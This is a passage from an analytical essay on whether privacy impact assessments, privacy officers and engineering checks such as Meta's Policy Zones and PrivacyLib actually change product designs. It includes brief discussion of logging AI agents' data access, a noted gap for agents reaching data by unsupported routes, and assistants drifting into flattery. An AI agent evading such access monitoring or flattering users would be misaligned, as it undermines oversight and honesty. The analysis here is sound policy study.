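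GAO's figures give some support to placing reviewers inside operating units. Of the eleven parts of DHS that had published PIAs by early 2007, only three had their own privacy officers, but those three produced 57% of the PIAs. This may be because the units with the most sensitive projects were most likely to get a privacy officer. Bamberger and Mulligan write that every operational division had one under Kelly, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's count. OMB also asked on its budget form whether each major system had a PIA, and privacy staff told GAO that the threat of losing funds had encouraged units to conduct them.

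GAO's *Privacy* (2022) reports a later survey of 24 large agencies, 20 of which said that PIAs generally helped influence system design. Yet only six always started them early enough to influence design decisions, and 13 could not always hold staff accountable for starting on time. Privacy officials were describing their own programmes, so their admissions are easier to believe than their praise. At half of the agencies, the senior privacy official was the chief information officer or that officer's deputy, who also had to manage the agency's technology projects. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring a dedicated senior privacy official at every agency that lacked one. It noted that DHS and the Justice Department, which already had such officials by law, generally had comprehensive privacy policies, but it did not measure whether the two departments changed more designs.

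DHS's record since Kelly suggests that a strong post is not enough. Its immigration enforcement agency tracked migrants with ankle monitors and phone apps for nearly 20 years without conducting a PIA for the programme, according to EPIC. The agency argued that an older PIA for another system covered the programme. Outsiders can rarely force an agency to conduct a PIA, because courts have generally not accepted that EPIC has standing to sue over a missing one. Privacy groups mostly lack the threat of an injunction that environmental groups had.

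### When reviewers lose their authority

Kelly left in September 2005. DHS took ten months to appoint a permanent successor, who had little experience with privacy policy beyond legal notices and records requests. Chertoff meanwhile created a central policy office that drew authority away from the privacy office. Bamberger and Mulligan concluded that the good results had depended too much on one official and a sympathetic boss, and suggested that Congress should write the privacy officer's independence into law.

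More recent events at DHS have been harsher. *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026) describes how, in March 2025, the Trump administration told hundreds of employees in three of the department's internal oversight offices that it was firing them. These offices dealt with civil rights, immigration detention and immigration services, not privacy. In December 2025, the privacy office ordered staff to label as drafts all future privacy threshold analyses, the short forms that determine whether a system needs a PIA. The label was meant to exempt them from public records requests. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS directs privacy compliance assessments be labeled drafts exempt from disclosure* summarises WIRED reporting that DHS removed several privacy and records officials at the border agency who had questioned whether the labelling was legal. The Freedom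 of the Press Foundation, a campaign group, says DHS fired someone over the release of an analysis of Mobile Fortify, an app that lets immigration officers scan people's faces without their consent.

DHS staff can keep completing these forms, so the completion rate need not fall. But the public can no longer read them, and reviewers know what happened to colleagues who objected. If Bamberger and Mulligan are right, these changes should make the department's new systems worse for privacy, although outsiders will find that hard to check without the analyses.

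The same weakness can affect rules about AI. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the policy allows DHS's chief AI officer to waive any requirement, including the prohibitions on certain uses. Whether the prohibitions prevent those uses now depends on how readily one official grants waivers.

### Privacy officers in companies

Bamberger and Mulligan also studied companies. For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They were most impressed by leading companies in the United States and Germany, even though the two countries have very different privacy laws. In both, they found senior privacy officers who had access to top management and a network of staff in the business units. In early interviews for the project, privacy officers stressed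 that somebody in each unit should be personally responsible for privacy. (Some software companies now give a similar role to an engineer on each team, known as a privacy champion.)

The book argues that vague law can help privacy officers. The Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for treating customers unfairly without having listed every forbidden practice in advance. A privacy officer therefore had to think about what customers would expect, and could use the risk of an investigation or a scandal to win arguments with colleagues. Edelman, however, thought vague law let companies follow their own procedures instead of serving the law's purpose. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the company fears the regulator.

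Waldman objects that Bamberger and Mulligan asked the wrong people. When he interviewed engineers for *Designing Without Privacy*, he found that the privacy officers' ambitions mostly had not reached them. Many thought privacy meant giving notice or keeping data secure, and made design decisions without talking to privacy staff. A chief privacy officer can sincerely describe an excellent programme that has little effect on the people writing the code. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose well-regarded officers, so the companies they studied were probably better than average.

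This objection is strong against treating the interviews as evidence about products, but weaker against the theory. Waldman's engineers mostly worked without an embedded privacy specialist, whose presence is one of the conditions Bamberger and Mulligan consider important. Neither project compared designs before and after a review, so we can't tell from either how often a well-placed privacy officer changes a product.

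### What this view predicts

If authority and scrutiny are what matter, a company could keep its assessment form and still get different results by changing who uses it. A reviewer who can hold a release and reports to the head of the company should get more problems fixed than one who advises the product manager. The difference should be largest for expensive fixes, which the sceptics expect companies to avoid. Taking away the reviewer's authority should lower the fix rate even if staff still complete every form. Copying a good form should achieve little by itself. The Justice Department adopted DHS's PIA guidance and template with only minor changes, and on this view its reviews should have improved only where its privacy staff also had the standing to use them.

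Scrutiny should matter most when it comes early. Suppose an AI developer plans to train a model on users' approval ratings, and a reviewer worries that this will make it flatter people. If outside experts see the plan before training, they might persuade the company to use a different reward signal. If they first see the finished model a week before launch, they are more likely to get the company to add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to flatter.

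Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge a tension in this advice. A reviewer who sits with the engineers hears about problems early but may come to share their priorities, while engineers may stop telling an independent reviewer things. They suggest both a powerful central office and specialists in each unit, which is expensive. It is also slow if each review resembles a privacy impact assessment. DHS needed about six months for one assessment, while an AI developer can change a system prompt several times in a week.

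## The view that principles must become checks inside the engineering work

Engineers who build checking tools worry less about the reviewer's rank than about how a problem reaches the person who can fix it. In their view, a principle becomes binding only when a tool checks every change against it or the system itself blocks what the principle forbids. The best-known evidence comes from a Facebook program that looks for ordinary bugs.

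### The same tool at a different moment

Infer is a static analysis tool, meaning it looks for faults in source code without running it. A typical fault is a null pointer error, in which an app tries to use an object that does not exist and often crashes. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, describe the company's first attempt to use it. Every night, Infer analysed all the code of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 issues from the list to the developers who seemed best able to resolve them, but the developers fixed almost none.

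The team then ran Infer whenever an engineer submitted a change for review, and Infer posted its findings as comments in the review tool. The fix rate rose to over 70%.

This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. A developer who receives a report about old code has to put her current problem aside and work out how the old code behaves, whereas during a review she already has the relevant code in her head. The other was relevance. It is often unclear who should fix an old bug, and the person who introduced it may have left the company, but whoever wrote a new change is usually the right person to ask about it. A change under review is probably also easier to alter, since nothing else depends on it yet.

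False alarms, which tool builders often blame when developers ignore their tools, cannot explain the difference between the two deployments, because the rate was the same in both. The Infer team had worked to reduce that rate, which it thought was below 20%. Speed may matter more. Infer took about 15 minutes on an average change, and the team thought a tool that took an hour could comment too late to be useful.

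The comparison is striking, but it was not a controlled experiment. It included at most a few dozen issues from the nightly list, and these probably differed from the issues raised in review. The nightly list covered the whole app, including old code, while the review comments normally covered only faults that the change introduced. A developer could reasonably put off fixing an old fault that nobody had complained about. The team also counted an issue as fixed when the engineer edited the change so that the report disappeared, even though the edit may not have removed the danger.

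Still, these doubts are unlikely to explain a jump from nearly zero to 70%, and the high rate lasted. When Facebook released Infer to the public in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%, for a version that reported only null pointer errors and leaks of memory and other resources. By 2019 developers had resolved more than 100,000 of the issues Infer had flagged. The fix rate was lower, at roughly 50%, for concurrency errors, in which two parts of a program interfere with each other by using the same data at once.

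A second Facebook tool, Zoncolan, complicates the lesson. It looks for security and privacy flaws in the website's more than 100 million lines of code. It checks every change, and can either comment directly or alert a security engineer, who may block the change. It also lists flaws in existing code, much as Infer's failed nightly list did, but sends the list to security engineers. Distefano and colleagues report that in one six-month period, the checks on changes prevented 211 severe issues and the list revealed another 122. People acted on about 80% of Zoncolan's reports, although for the list, this could mean that a security engineer had filed a task for a product team.

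So a list outside the workflow can work when someone has the job of reading it and the authority to send work to other teams. This fits Bamberger and Mulligan's case for specialists with authority. The Infer result probably depends less on timing itself than on finding an owner for each problem with the time and knowledge to act on it. Commenting on a change is an easy way to find that person.

### Why crashes are an easy case

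Nobody at Facebook wanted the app to crash. When Infer flagged a line that could crash it, the engineer who wrote the line had no reason to argue and could often fix it in a few minutes. If a tool instead comments that a change "may not respect users' privacy", the engineer can reply that it does and mark the comment as resolved. Even if she agrees, the fix might mean switching off a default that her manager is counting on for growth. The sceptics already expect companies to make corrections that take little effort or protect the company. Fixing crashes does both, so Infer's fix rate is not evidence against their view.

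The problem also has to be present in the material a tool checks. Infer can follow a missing object through a chain of functions because the whole chain is in the code, but checking code this way would not reveal the flattery that a new reward signal may produce.

A check on a code change comes late, because by the time an engineer submits code, her team has usually decided what to build. Critics of the State Department's passport chip ran into the same problem. An automated comment might get a retention period shortened, but it is very unlikely to get a feature abandoned.

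The Zoncolan team turned general worries into specific checks by listing severe past bugs and asking how static analysis could have caught each one. Most needed no check because the programming language or a newer framework had already made them impossible. For the rest, the team wrote rules and refined them with security engineers. In 2019, only about a third of Zoncolan's categories ran on new code changes; the others were available only to the security engineers.

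A company could treat privacy the same way. If an upgrade once switched on location sharing for existing users, engineers could write a test for that or, better, redesign the settings so that no upgrade can change them. Over the years the company would build up a useful collection of checks, but they would cover only the mistakes it had already made, which may be a small part of what its privacy principle was meant to prevent.

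### Turning a promise about data into infrastructure

Meta has tried something more ambitious with purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation uses personal data only for the purposes it has stated. Facebook Dating, for example, lets members enter their religion and uses it to suggest matches. Meta says it will not use this information to personalise other Facebook products. That promise is easier to write in a privacy impact assessment than to keep, because the information passes through web servers, logs, databases and AI training, and an engineer who finds a column called "religion" two years later may never have heard of the promise.

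Meta (2024) reports that it used to rely on checks at individual points, such as a condition in the code or a list of who could open a table. These checks needed frequent audits because the code kept changing, and protecting a table did not protect copies of it. Meta therefore built Privacy Aware Infrastructure, in which restrictions follow the data.

Meta's process starts with labels that describe the data. Its classifiers originally scanned data separately from developers' normal work, which Meta (2025) concedes caused problems with accuracy and timeliness. For instance, a scanner could not tell whether a long number was a time or a user's ID. Developers now label data when they create it, with the help of automated suggestions. Infer also succeeded only after it was moved into developers' normal work, although Meta gives no before-and-after figures for its change to labelling.

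Labelling data is still difficult. Meta's *Privacy-Aware Infrastructure in the AI-Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which may hold a person's age or the time a server should keep a temporary file. Fixed rules settle about 85% of cases and a language model handles the rest, with people reviewing the uncertain and sensitive ones. Meta acknowledges that an error in a label carries through to every later control. It also describes a classifier that looked accurate overall because it labelled nearly everything as non-sensitive, but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category.

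Engineers then need to know where the labelled data goes, which Meta calls its lineage. They trace it partly by analysing code and partly with Privacy Probes, which sample the data entering and leaving a running system and compare the two. In Meta's (2025) example, a user enters "Atheist" and the same word appears in a log, so the tool records a match with high confidence. If the software instead turns a list of religions into the number 2, the values no longer match, and a person has to decide whether the log still contains religious information.

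Policy Zones is the part that enforces the promise. Its basic rule is that data derived from restricted data must carry restrictions at least as strict as the original's. Engineers first run a new restriction in logging mode, which reports violations without stopping them. They can deal with each violation by labelling the destination, cutting off the data flow, or reclassifying the flow, which means declaring that the restricted data does not reach the destination. Once they have dealt with every violation, they switch to enforcement, and Policy Zones blocks any new ones.

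Meta says that implementing a complex requirement can take hundreds or thousands of engineers, and that integrating the technology with its main systems took years. Few companies could commit that much effort, but a smaller company has less data to track and may get most of the benefit by keeping sensitive data in one place with few copies.

### One query, step by step

Meta's systems run these checks through a common library called PrivacyLib, described in *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, October 2026). Previously, engineers had to build each new privacy requirement into each system separately, which could take months. Now they connect a system to PrivacyLib once. If software can check a new requirement at the moment of access, they can add it as a module that all the connected systems share.

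An example in Meta (2025) shows what happens to the information Meta keeps about Messenger messages other than their content, such as when they were delivered. Suppose an engineer wants to count how many messages each user sends per day.

1. Messenger's servers record the delivery information through a logger, to which an engineer has attached the label MESSAGING_DATA. Policy Zones verifies that the queue receiving the records carries the label too.
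2. The records arrive in a table in Meta's data warehouse, again with the label.
3. The engineer writes a query that reads this table every day and puts the counts in a new table. Before the query runs, a parser works out what it reads, what it does to the data and where it writes the result.
4. A policy service looks up the purposes that Meta allows for MESSAGING_DATA and compares them with the purpose of this query. It also checks that the new table has the label.
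5. If the query passes, the policy service issues a cryptographically signed token. The warehouse's permission service checks the token before it releases any data. In the past it would have known only that a certain person wanted to read a certain table, and nothing about where the data would go next.

If the new table has no label, the system may add one automatically when the engineer's intention is clear. Otherwise, she gets an error message with suggested fixes while she is still working on the query. She does not need to remember the privacy policy or find a privacy officer, and she cannot pass the check by writing a persuasive answer in a form.

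Meta applies the same approach to AI training. A spam-filtering model can carry the MESSAGING_DATA label, which allows it to be trained on the delivery records and applies the same restriction to its outputs. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), a training job on protected data from Meta's AI glasses starts only if the company permits every dataset in the job to be used for that purpose.

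### Blocking, recording and AI agents

PrivacyLib has enforcing modules, such as Policy Zones, which can block access to data, and observing modules, such as Privacy Probes, which only record it. An observing module cannot break a product by mistake, so engineers can introduce it more easily, and its records can reveal flows that nobody knew about. But the records help enforce a principle only if somebody reads them and acts on them. If nobody has that job, they may go largely unused, as Infer's nightly list did.

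Recording is more important for Meta's internal AI agents, because people may not know in advance which data an agent will need. A conventional program reads the tables its author specified, whereas an agent decides what to read as it works. Hahn and Alva (2026) point out in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that such a system may access more than its task requires and act before the user understands what has happened. An assessment written before release cannot list accesses the agent has not yet chosen, which is a good reason to check each access when it occurs.

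When one of Meta's agents uses a tool to fetch data, the request carries information about the agent to PrivacyLib, which links the access to the agent's session. A module called Agent Observability records these accesses, and other modules can use the same information to block an operation. Systems already connected to PrivacyLib got the new module without more integration work. However, this works only for tool calls on paths that Meta supports, and an agent that reached data by another route would not carry the same identification.

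The records also create a privacy risk. Liu (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, tested whether language models could infer facts about users from agents' tool calls alone. Across 4,000 agent runs based on invented users, the models succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 18% for guessing from general knowledge. The leak is fairly small, but linking several sessions made it worse, and Meta makes its records useful by linking accesses to sessions. A company that records everything its agents do therefore needs rules about who may read the records and how long to keep them.

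### What Meta leaves out

Nearly everything public about this system comes from the engineers who built it. Meta also has a commercial reason to present it favourably. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, reports that the company is making privacy central to its new products, including its AI assistant Muse.

Meta's published figures mostly describe scale. PrivacyLib performs billions of checks every second, and Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets. These numbers are a bit like a completion rate for assessments, because they show that checks ran. Meta does not report how many prohibited uses the checks stopped, or how many legitimate ones they stopped by mistake. It says it measures how often its labels are right and how many sensitive items they miss, but gives no overall results. It also does not say how often engineers ask to reclassify data and get approval, how long restrictions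 stay in logging mode, or what share of its data flows remains outside the system. Without at least some of these figures, readers cannot tell how much less often Meta misuses data than it did before.

The design is still meaningful evidence, because a company that only wanted documents for regulators could have bought them for far less than years of engineering work cost. But showing that a mechanism works does not measure its effect, and checks before release often miss problems. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys in which 42% to 52% of companies that test AI before release had shipped a feature in the past year that passed the tests and later failed. The companies were reporting on themselves, and not all the failures involved privacy. Even so, passing a check is weaker evidence than engineers tend to hope.

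### Somebody still has to choose the rule

The main objection to the engineers' view is that software can enforce only what somebody has formalised. Purpose limitation is unusually suitable because it is largely about where data goes, which computers can track. It is much harder to see how Policy Zones could enforce "respect the user". Automated accessibility checkers have the same limit, since they can test only the criteria a program can judge. If a company concentrates on the parts of a principle it can automate, the other parts may get less attention than they did when a person reviewed the whole product.

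Meta ran into a version of this problem even with purpose limitation. Its original rules could express intricate policies, but engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. Meta replaced these rules with simple labels and moved the complications into reclassification, where the safeguards include routine review by human experts. The system therefore still relies on judgement about exceptions, and an expert who approves them too easily can make a strict rule ineffective without changing it. The system also has technical gaps, because some of Meta's processing uses general-purpose code that is harder to track than database queries. For now, the company protects some of that data by keeping it separate.

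Somebody also has to decide which purposes are allowed. Meta introduced Policy Zones with a joke example in which engineers may use "banana data" for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. The software can enforce this rule, but it cannot determine whether banana bread should be allowed. The real system stores the allowed purposes in a central configuration. If someone authorized to edit it added advertising to the purposes allowed for religious views, the same checks would permit a use they previously blocked. The system also cannot determine whether Facebook Dating should ask about religion at all.

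A sceptic like Waldman could see this as a more convincing form of symbolic compliance, with billions of checks per second enforcing whatever the company had already decided to do. The engineers can reasonably reply that a written list of allowed purposes is at least definite. A privacy officer or regulator can read "religious views: dating matches only" and object to it, but can't do much with "we respect your privacy". This helps only if the officer or regulator can see the list and has some power over it. The engineers' view therefore needs something from Bamberger and Mulligan's, because authority determines the rule that the tooling then makes hard for thousands of engineers to ignore.

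### What the engineers expect

If the engineers are right, a company could get many more problems fixed by reporting them on the changes that cause them instead of in a monthly document, without altering its principle, reviewers or reporting lines. Principles with an automated check should fare better than those without, even within one company under the same managers. An impact assessment should alter a product mainly when it produces a requirement that a later test or control enforces. If engineers dismissed comments about privacy or flattery at review time as readily as they ignored Infer's nightly list, that would be strong evidence against this view.

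This view also differs from Bamberger and Mulligan's in what it predicts when a strong reviewer such as Nuala O'Connor Kelly leaves. A check in the software should keep working under a weak successor until somebody switches it off or edits the rule, and a company can require approval for either change.

For AI, a rule against flattery will probably have little effect until a behavioural test for it runs on every new prompt and model, and a bad result can delay the release. A developer's AI will probably break written rules that lack such a test more often than rules that have one. Problems are also likely to build up if a test compares each version only with the previous one. If every update makes the assistant abandon one or two more correct answers out of 200 under pressure from users, each change can pass as negligible, but after 20 updates the assistant will give in far more often than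 anyone approved.

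## Do privacy impact assessments change designs?

The sceptics, Bamberger and Mulligan, and the engineers make different predictions about when an assessment changes a design. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing designs from before and after assessment, but they rarely have. They have mostly asked privacy professionals about their work, and a few have read the finished assessments.

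### What 45 studies add up to

For their 2024 scoping review, Iwaya and colleagues searched four scientific databases for the terms "privacy impact assessment" and "data protection impact assessment" and found 746 records. Two reviewers screened these without seeing each other's decisions, and a third settled disagreements. They kept work that involved real projects or practitioners, and dropped papers that only proposed a method or tried one on an invented case. This left 42 papers, and they found three more by following citations.

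Seventeen of the 45 publications that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed are at least partly first-hand accounts, including descriptions of how Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone ran their assessments. Thirty contain original research, of which 28 used qualitative methods and four used surveys (two used both). The reviewers marked down 18 of the 28 qualitative studies for not describing clearly how they collected their data, and 23 for not describing how they analysed it. Bamberger and Mulligan's 2012 chapter on PIAs in US agencies failed on both points. The reviewers still judged the results of 27 of the 28 credible, which seems generous.

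The surveys are not much better. Only one had a representative sample, and it surveyed 17 of the EU's 27 national privacy regulators rather than the organisations that carry out PIAs.

The review ranks benefits and obstacles by how many studies mention them. The most often mentioned benefit was complying with the law and dealing with regulators. Protecting people from harm came third, after a category of advice on doing PIAs well. The most often mentioned obstacle was the method itself, which practitioners found too complicated or too subjective. Badly conducted assessments came next, followed by perfunctory ones, a category that includes assessments done too late to matter. Difficulty getting the recommended measures implemented ranked only 13th of 17.

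That low rank is not very reassuring, because researchers who ask about the assessment process will mostly hear about the process itself, and many assessors have moved on by the time engineers act on their report. One practitioner whose work the review covers described clients who did not welcome many of the recommendations, and tension over final wording that could hide the main problems from critics. Compliance ranking first fits the sceptics' view, but a company can value a PIA mainly for compliance and still improve a product because of it.

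### What professionals say happens

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, 19 of them from European countries, between February and April 2025. They included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers (DPOs), who advise an organisation on data protection law and monitor whether it complies. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and then through referrals, much as Waldman did, and they do not claim that their results apply to the whole profession.

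Five interviewees said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, and one of them said this made things "more difficult to change". Five interviewees, including two from the first group, said they repeat the assessment as a project develops. Twelve described assessments as separate from the organisation's wider project or risk management, while nine built them into it. These counts are rough, as the paper's own table of challenges lists late starts for only three interviewees.

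Some projects avoid a full assessment. One interviewee warned that a screening form that asks whether a project uses personal data makes it easy to answer "no". Waldman similarly described engineers who ticked "no" in every box. The interviewee recommended asking about specific types of data, such as names and biometric data.

The people whose data is at stake seldom take part in privacy impact assessments. Of the 21 interviewees who discussed involving them, 11 said it happened rarely or never, and five said they did it, for example through questionnaires or focus groups. The assessor's colleagues can also be left out. One consultant said that in 99% of cases a single person has all the data protection duties.

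*Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the same months, gives a less bleak picture of the teams. It collected 29 usable responses, mostly from large organisations. More than four-fifths of the teams included an IT expert, a DPO and a specialist in the kind of project being assessed. However, 13 of the 29 teams had only two to four people, and only five included a representative of the people affected. The researchers recruited through professional associations and social media, so their respondents probably care more about assessments than most. Even so, 23 of them named the complexity of the data processing among their three biggest challenges, so an IT expert on the team evidently does not make a system easy to assess.

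Assessors do not always check whether organisations carry out their recommendations. Of the eleven interviewees who discussed this with Wairimu and colleagues, six follow up themselves and one has negotiated a right to send in auditors. The other four either could see little or nothing of what happened next or took no part in it. One consultant said that a finished DPIA is set aside and eventually forgotten. *Challenges in assessing privacy impact* (Ferra, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reports similar accounts from focus groups of 16 people, mainly consultants and DPOs, held four months before the GDPR took effect. Participants described assessments that organisations put "on a shelf" and later cited only as a metric. Making assessments compulsory does not seem to have ended this practice.

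A few interviewees had leverage over projects. One said they would stop a project if all of it turned out to be high risk, and another blocks any activity whose risks are too high. At a third person's company, senior leaders must formally accept any high risk that the team cannot reduce in time. But a data manager in Brazil said projects could go ahead while teams were still working on the safeguards, with the organisation accepting the risk in the meantime.

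The interviewers' questions included whether a PIA had led to changes in the system or its specifications, but the paper does not report how many people said yes. It does give examples of measures that followed assessments, including updated privacy notices, staff training, limits on how the organisation could use certain data, and deletion of data from some of its systems. The limits and deletions change how an organisation treats people's data, but a new notice or training course may leave the system unchanged.

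Hansen and colleagues asked respondents to rate the results of their own assessments, but did not ask about design changes. Of the 29 respondents, 17 chose "good" or "very good" and only one chose "poor".

### What a regulator found in 79 assessments

Reading data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) avoids some of the problems with asking the people who wrote them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, collected and analysed 79 of their DPIAs. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) reports that 37 of them did not properly assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which is the main purpose of a DPIA. Many relied too heavily on information security methods, which are good at finding ways a system can fail but can miss the harm it causes when it works as planned.

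Some institutions identified a risk when they screened a project but left it out of the full assessment. One DPIA referred to "possible measures" without naming any. Only 45 of the 79 DPIAs documented any input from the data protection officer, and institutions sometimes ignored or overruled the officer's advice. Only three documented any consultation with representatives of the people affected.

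The EDPS also found that the best assessments came from checklists that gave examples and made the author justify each ticked box in writing. This counts against the sceptics' prediction that better forms achieve nothing, and the common template that European regulators are developing may well improve the documents. But the EDPS was grading documents, and a sceptic can reply that a well-argued DPIA may still describe an unchanged system. The sample consisted of projects on which the institutions had decided not to consult the EDPS, so it may leave out the riskiest ones.

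### Snapchat's chatbot

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) obtained successive versions of one data protection impact assessment (DPIA). In January 2023 Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, began considering a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It completed its first DPIA on 24 February and launched the chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers three days later. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records that about 35% of My AI's daily UK users over the next seven weeks were aged 13 to 17. On 19 April Snap opened the chatbot to everyone in the UK, where Snapchat had 21 million monthly users, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

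Snap met the ICO the day after that wider release. When the ICO later asked to see the DPIA, Snap declined, describing it as a "live document", and the ICO had to demand it formally. By the end of May Snap had handed over four versions. In October 2023 the ICO provisionally found that Snap had launched My AI without an adequate assessment, for four reasons:

- Snap had not systematically described what My AI did with people's data.
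- It had not considered whether the processing was necessary and proportionate, given how generative AI changed the data it handled.
- It had not properly assessed the risks of targeting teenagers with marketing, of collecting sensitive information on a large scale, or of users failing to understand what happened to their data.
- It had not set out measures to deal with the risks.

All four versions had also recorded that a high risk to teenagers would remain after Snap's safeguards. Under the UK GDPR, this would have required Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded the conclusion by mistake, and the ICO accepted this. But the mistake went uncorrected for three months in a document about a product used by many children, which suggests that nobody at Snap was relying on that part of the DPIA to make decisions. Snap also said that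 its detailed risk assessments were in separate internal documents, so it may have done more review than the DPIA shows.

The ICO proposed an order that would have barred Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the ICO approved a new DPIA. Snap produced a fifth version less than seven weeks later. It described the processing in much more detail, considered how generative AI differed from Snap's existing technology, assessed the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds specifically, and explained how far each safeguard would reduce each risk. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this version complied with the law and did not issue the order. The ICO (2024) described the investigation as a warning to industry.

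It is much less clear whether My AI itself changed. The ICO's summary of its decision lists only improvements to the analysis. Snap told the ICO about safeguards in the product, such as checking OpenAI's answers against a list of terms and replying to some queries with vetted self-help material, but we can't credit the investigation with any of these without knowing which ones My AI already had in February. The ICO ruled only on Snap's duties to assess risks and consult the regulator, not on whether My AI otherwise complied with data protection law. The short summary in the ICO's *Other decisions* also describes the result of the investigation as a revised DPIA.

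The Snap case offers some support to Bamberger and Mulligan, and some to the sceptics. Snap failed four times to write an adequate assessment, then wrote one soon after a regulator threatened to halt the product. But the sceptics can point out that a document was enough to satisfy the regulator.

### Conditions that seem to matter

Privacy impact assessments probably change designs sometimes, more often by restricting a use of data than by getting a feature dropped, but nobody knows how frequently this happens. The sceptics are right about a large share of the documents, but their claim that assessments don't change designs has barely been tested. Few design changes are well documented, so any account of what they have in common is tentative.

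Practitioners in many of the studies say that assessments achieve more when they start early, and no other factor has such wide support. Nearly all of this evidence is opinion, though. Organisations that start early probably also care more about privacy, so their assessments could look more effective even if timing made no difference. Late criticism can also change a design, as it did when shielding and encryption were added to the US passport.

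Technical detail in an assessment is probably necessary for most design changes but not enough to cause them, though the evidence for its importance is limited to a few examples. A reviewer cannot object to a data flow that nobody has described, and one of Wairimu and colleagues' interviewees complained of DPIAs done by lawyers who could not discuss how the system worked. Homeland Security's privacy office, which got credit for improving the passport card, wrote unusually detailed PIAs. Snap's fifth DPIA was also detailed, but it is not known to have changed the chatbot.

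Organisations clearly take the paperwork seriously when reviewers have the power to delay a project. The evidence that this power changes designs is weaker, and consists mainly of a few cases at Homeland Security and interviewees who say they would block a risky project. Reviewers who can only advise can be overruled, as data protection officers were at some EU institutions.

Following up on recommendations has the strongest argument in its favour, but there is almost no data on whether it works. A recommendation changes nothing unless somebody carries it out, and Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that sending each problem to somebody who can fix it helps. But none of these studies measured whether organisations that check on their recommendations have a higher fix rate than those that don't.

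### A study that could settle it

A few large organisations could answer most of these questions by randomly assigning projects to be assessed either within a few weeks of the first proposal or shortly before launch. Both groups would still get a DPIA before any processing began, as the GDPR requires.

Each team would save its design when it proposed the project, just before the late group's assessment, and at launch. Experts who did not know which group a project belonged to would compare the versions. They would look for differences that matter to users, such as what data the product collects, how long the company keeps it, who can see it, what the defaults are, and whether the team dropped a feature.

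The most useful time to compare the groups is just before the late group's assessment, when only the early group has been reviewed. The late group's designs then show what teams change without a review. If 40% of the early group had made a substantial privacy improvement by then and 20% of the late group had, the review would account for about half of the early group's improvements. Comparing the groups again at launch would show how much of the difference a late review can make up. The study would miss some of the benefit of reviews, because teams in the late group would know that one was coming and might improve their designs in advance.

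Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 80 projects in each group, and more if the same teams ran several of them. The EU institutions that the EDPS surveyed conducted only 242 DPIAs between 2018 and 2024, so a study there would take too long. But four of the 29 organisations in Hansen and colleagues' survey had done more than 25 in the previous year, and a few companies like those could finish one within two years.

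The organisations could also randomly choose half the projects in each group and give their reviewers the power to hold a release. If the sceptics are right, the early and late groups should differ only in fixes that take little work, whether or not reviewers have that power. Bamberger and Mulligan would expect changes that take a lot of work to appear mainly where reviewers could hold the release. To test the engineers' view, the researchers could record which recommendations became automated tests or access controls, and check a year after launch whether those had lasted better than the rest.

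## Do engineers act on principles they must interpret themselves?

A PIA leaves the interpretation of privacy principles mainly to an assessor, whereas privacy by design leaves much of it to the people who build the system. Regulators have long recommended privacy by design, and the GDPR requires part of it, so it is a good test of whether engineers readily turn general principles into specific requirements. Interviews suggest that many do not. They work with a much narrower idea of privacy than Cavoukian's, or they think privacy is somebody else's job.

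### Two voice assistants and one principle

One of the principles in Cavoukian's *The 7 Foundational Principles* is respect for user privacy, which means designers should put the individual's interests first by offering "strong privacy defaults, appropriate notice, and empowering user-friendly options". In 2017, Google and Apple could both have claimed to do this with their voice assistants, even though they handled people's recordings in opposite ways.

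Google listed the recordings under the user's account and provided a tool for searching and managing them. Apple labelled recordings from its assistant, Siri, with a random identifier kept separate from the user's Apple account. After six months, it could keep a copy without that identifier for up to two years. When the researcher Michael Veale asked Apple for his data, the company refused, citing privacy by design. It told him it had not built any tool for retrieving the recordings, as Veale, Binns and Ausloos report in *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash* (2018).

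A company must choose whether to list recordings under the user's account. If it does, the user can check what the company holds, but so can anyone who breaks into the account. If it does not, a thief will find it harder to work out whose recordings he has stolen, but the user cannot see them or have them deleted. An engineer told only to respect the user's privacy could build either system and believe she had followed the instruction.

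Cavoukian's more detailed guidance supports both designs. Under respect for user privacy, she includes people's access to the information an organisation holds about them, which favours Google's design. Under privacy by default, she tells designers to minimise how easily anyone can link data to a person, which favours Apple's. She also describes trade-offs as often unnecessary, and Apple could have reduced this one by showing users the random identifier. Veale and colleagues criticise Apple for hiding it, because users could have used it to prove that recordings were theirs. But anybody who got hold of the phone could presumably have done the same, so some of the conflict would have remained.

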